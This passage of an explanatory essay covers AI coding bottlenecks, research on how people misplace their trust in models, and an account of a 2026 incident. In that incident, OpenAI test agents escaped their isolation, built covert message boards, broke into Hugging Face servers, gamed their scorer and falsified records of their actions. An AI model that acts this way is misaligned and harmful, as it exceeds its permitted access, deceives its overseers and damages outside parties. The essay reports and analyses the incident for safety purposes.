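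Human review then failed to keep pace with the gains. The company's pull requests more than tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but that measure would miss unnoticed faults and code that will be hard to maintain.

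*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the effects of coding tools from writing code to releasing and using software, with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40 per cent. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 per cent. According to MIT Sloan's account of the study, developers produced only 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not increase.

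The economists explain this with the weak-link hypothesis, that the slowest step limits the whole process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. A standard formula for output Y with an elasticity of 0.25 is

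Y = [½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³]^(−1/3)

where A is the contribution of AI and H is that of people. The equal weights are only for illustration. If A and H both start at 1, so does Y. If A rises by 180 per cent to 2.8 and H stays the same, Y rises by only 24 per cent. Even an unlimited amount of AI work would raise Y by no more than 26 per cent. Further progress in coding would then bring almost nothing unless people also worked faster or machines took over the steps that people still do.

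Such a bottleneck is weak evidence about whether the machines are intelligent. If the company had hired twice as many excellent human programmers and no extra reviewers, their pull requests would have piled up too. The time people want to spend on apps also limits total use, whoever writes the code.

Companies could also use machines to review code, and many have started to. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of surveyed developers had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews. The results did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of reviewing so much AI-written code. The survey can't establish cause and effect, and interviews suggested that developers often turned to AI review because they already had too much to read.

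In AI projects themselves, people may also review AI-assisted code less often than other code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI code from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such traces. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

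### What people expect a model to do

A reviewer with too much to read has to decide which work to trust. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people make such decisions. People infer from one answer what else a model can do, and the paper calls the rule they use the "human generalization function".

They give an example in which a better model leads to worse results. One model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all three kinds of mathematics. If that user asks equal numbers of each kind of question, a third of the answers will be wrong. The user of the first model asks only about arithmetic and gets no wrong answers.

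Each trial of the survey worked as follows:

1. A participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly.
2. The participant saw how the model had answered a different question.
3. The participant revised the estimate.

The survey collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and economics to logic puzzles. Most random pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to. People's revisions were predictable enough that BERT, a small language model, could compare a pair that had changed people's beliefs with one that had not and correctly identify each 81 per cent of the time. Wrong answers were more likely than right ones to change people's minds.

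Vafa and colleagues then tested whether real models succeeded where people would expect them to. If a mistake costs α times as much as a correct answer gains, a sensible user relies on the model only when the estimated chance of success, b, is at least α/(1 + α). When mistakes and successes matter equally, the threshold is 50 per cent. When a mistake costs 99 times as much, it is 99 per cent. The score for each model was

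E[tb + α(1 − t)(1 − b)] / E[t + α(1 − t)]

where t is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not. Confidence earns credit when the model is right, and doubt earns credit when it is wrong.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion weights) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
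| Alpaca (7 billion weights) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Of the models tested, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best at the lowest threshold and worst at the highest. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The reversal appears in the table but is very small. At the 99 per cent threshold, nearly all the weight falls on questions that the model got wrong. A score of 0.379 means that people would have given GPT-4 a little over a 60 per cent chance of answering those questions correctly. The figure for Alpaca, a much weaker model, was only a percentage point or two lower. The calculation used 500 pairs of questions, and BERT predicted people's beliefs, which nobody measured for these particular models. The finding that people were overconfident about all the models is more secure than the ranking among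 them.

The models date from 2023 and earlier, and people have since had years of practice with language models. A repeat with current systems should also include a group who judge other people's answers. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show that the mistakes come from treating a machine like a person, since people also misjudge one another. Some of the examples do suggest this explanation. Llama-2, for instance, worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. Someone who saw a student solve the economics problem would expect the student to manage the arithmetic too, and would usually be right.

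The Remote Labor Index provides a more recent case of misplaced trust. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. Such a picture from a human architect is good evidence of a sound 3D model, because architects normally make the picture from the model. The same picture from GPT-5.5 was much weaker evidence, so the evidential claim applies to commercial work too.

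Using another AI system to do the checking didn't solve the problem. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The judge then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25 per cent for human evaluators, and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33 per cent. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. Its makers think it was too generous because checking a project properly means opening and inspecting it in professional software, which current models do poorly.

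### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were language models that could run programs and take many actions in a row. No person had told them to attack anyone.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. They ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and most used an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but agents found ways to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service and to reach the internet.

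OpenAI let outside researchers examine the incident. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. They gained control of several Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

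The agents were mostly trying to pass their test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some were impossible as set. Each task required the agent to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, and within hours the agents had worked out how to produce flags without solving the tasks. But they had read about the test online and expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained the flag. According to METR, the attack seemed aimed more at learning how the scorer worked than at stealing answers.

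They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't make that check, so the flags they already had would have been enough, and the attack on Hugging Face didn't improve their scores.

The agents do not seem to have been trying to do damage for its own sake. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's technical report, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the joint investigation, summarises its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The investigation found that the agents developed ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and small tests of this appeared in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts. But the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer.

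These conclusions about motive rest on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that influenced them. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, though they describe such agents as often unreliable. OpenAI defined the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential material. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and says the report discloses any removal of material important to its conclusions.

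The breach shows that a system can be dangerous whether or not its intelligence is human-like. The agents had the skill to find flaws, and they gained and used access that their developers had meant to deny them. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major one. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and that it wants independent researchers to study which "motives" lay behind the worst ones and how training produced those motives.

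Whether the agents were human-like is much harder to judge from their conduct. They divided up the work, asked one another for help and agreed on rules for when to wait. One wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the message board. People in their position might have done the same, but the agents had learned from enormous amounts of text in which people cooperate and get excited, so these words are weak evidence of what was going on inside them. Cheating on a test isn't distinctively human or alien. OpenAI compares it with a much older program that was supposed to win a boat race but circled to collect points instead.

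The two-weight model of chest scans shows how such behaviour can arise. The rules "solve the task as intended" and "make the scorer report success" lead to the same actions whenever the task is solvable and the scorer can't be fooled, so a developer can't tell from success on such tasks which rule an agent has learned. The rules lead to different actions when a task is impossible, as some of the ExploitGym tasks were. In this case training may even have favoured the wrong rule, because OpenAI found that agents cheated more and more during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that the training rewarded them for it.

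### Whether an unlike mind is more dangerous

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the difference between human and machine minds adds greatly to the danger. Training rewards a system's behaviour but can't directly set its motives, so the system may end up with any motive that happened to produce the rewarded behaviour. Similarly, evolution selected people for having descendants, which gave them a taste for sweet food that they now satisfy with calorie-free sweeteners. A machine begins with a different design and learns under different pressures, so they expect its motives to be stranger than ours and hard to foresee. They think a machine far more capable than people would pursue those motives at our expense, even if it didn't hate anyone.

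In their view, a predictor need not resemble what it predicts. A model could therefore describe kindness perfectly without being kind, which rules out an easy answer to this argument.

A better answer is that a language model learns more from human text than facts about people. Nearly everything it reads comes from writers who cared about things, and it learns concepts such as promising, cheating and harm along with the situations in which people use them. Later training then starts from a network that can already behave like a decent, helpful person. In Bayesian terms, pre-training may give human-like motives a high prior probability, so that a modest amount of further training is enough to select good ones. On this view, the comparison with evolution is misleading, because evolution had no record of human behaviour to start from.

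The Hugging Face transcripts support part of this answer. Some agents applied the human concept of authorisation without being prompted. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, then weighed this against its goal of finding a solution. The agents had evidently learned the concept, but hundreds of them joined the attack anyway. The transcripts are better evidence that agents acquire human concepts than that they acquire human values, although people also break rules they understand.

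That last comparison points to a weakness in both positions. Both tend to rest on the assumption that human motives are the safe ones, which history gives little reason to believe. Ambition, revenge, fear and group loyalty are as human as kindness, and people with ordinary motives have started wars and run frauds. Human wrongdoers also need sleep, grow old and usually depend on others who may refuse to cooperate. A machine with human ambition would escape many of those limits and could run as a thousand copies at once. Nor is a machine necessarily dangerous because it lacks human motives, since a chess program has nothing like them and threatens nobody.

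Some dangerous behaviour may not depend on the type of motive. A commenter on the Planned Obsolescence post suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways of doing so. The same steps would help with many goals, human or not. In its account, OpenAI attributes much of the trouble to agents that almost never gave up, which fits this suggestion.

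Unlikeness to humans adds to the danger most clearly by making a system's behaviour harder to predict. Test designers draw on their knowledge of how people go wrong, so they may overlook how a different kind of learner goes wrong. Suppose one system in ten would behave badly under unfamiliar conditions, and good systems always pass their safety tests. If tests catch 90 per cent of the bad ones, a system that passes has about a 1.1 per cent chance of being bad. If they catch only half, the chance is about 5.3 per cent.

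OpenAI's explanation of the message boards is an example. The company trains some agents to work in teams with a tool made for the purpose, and it believes that agents without the tool generalised from this training and found their own ways to communicate. An internal team had noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. They rebuilt the shared service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests, but within days the agents had a new message board.
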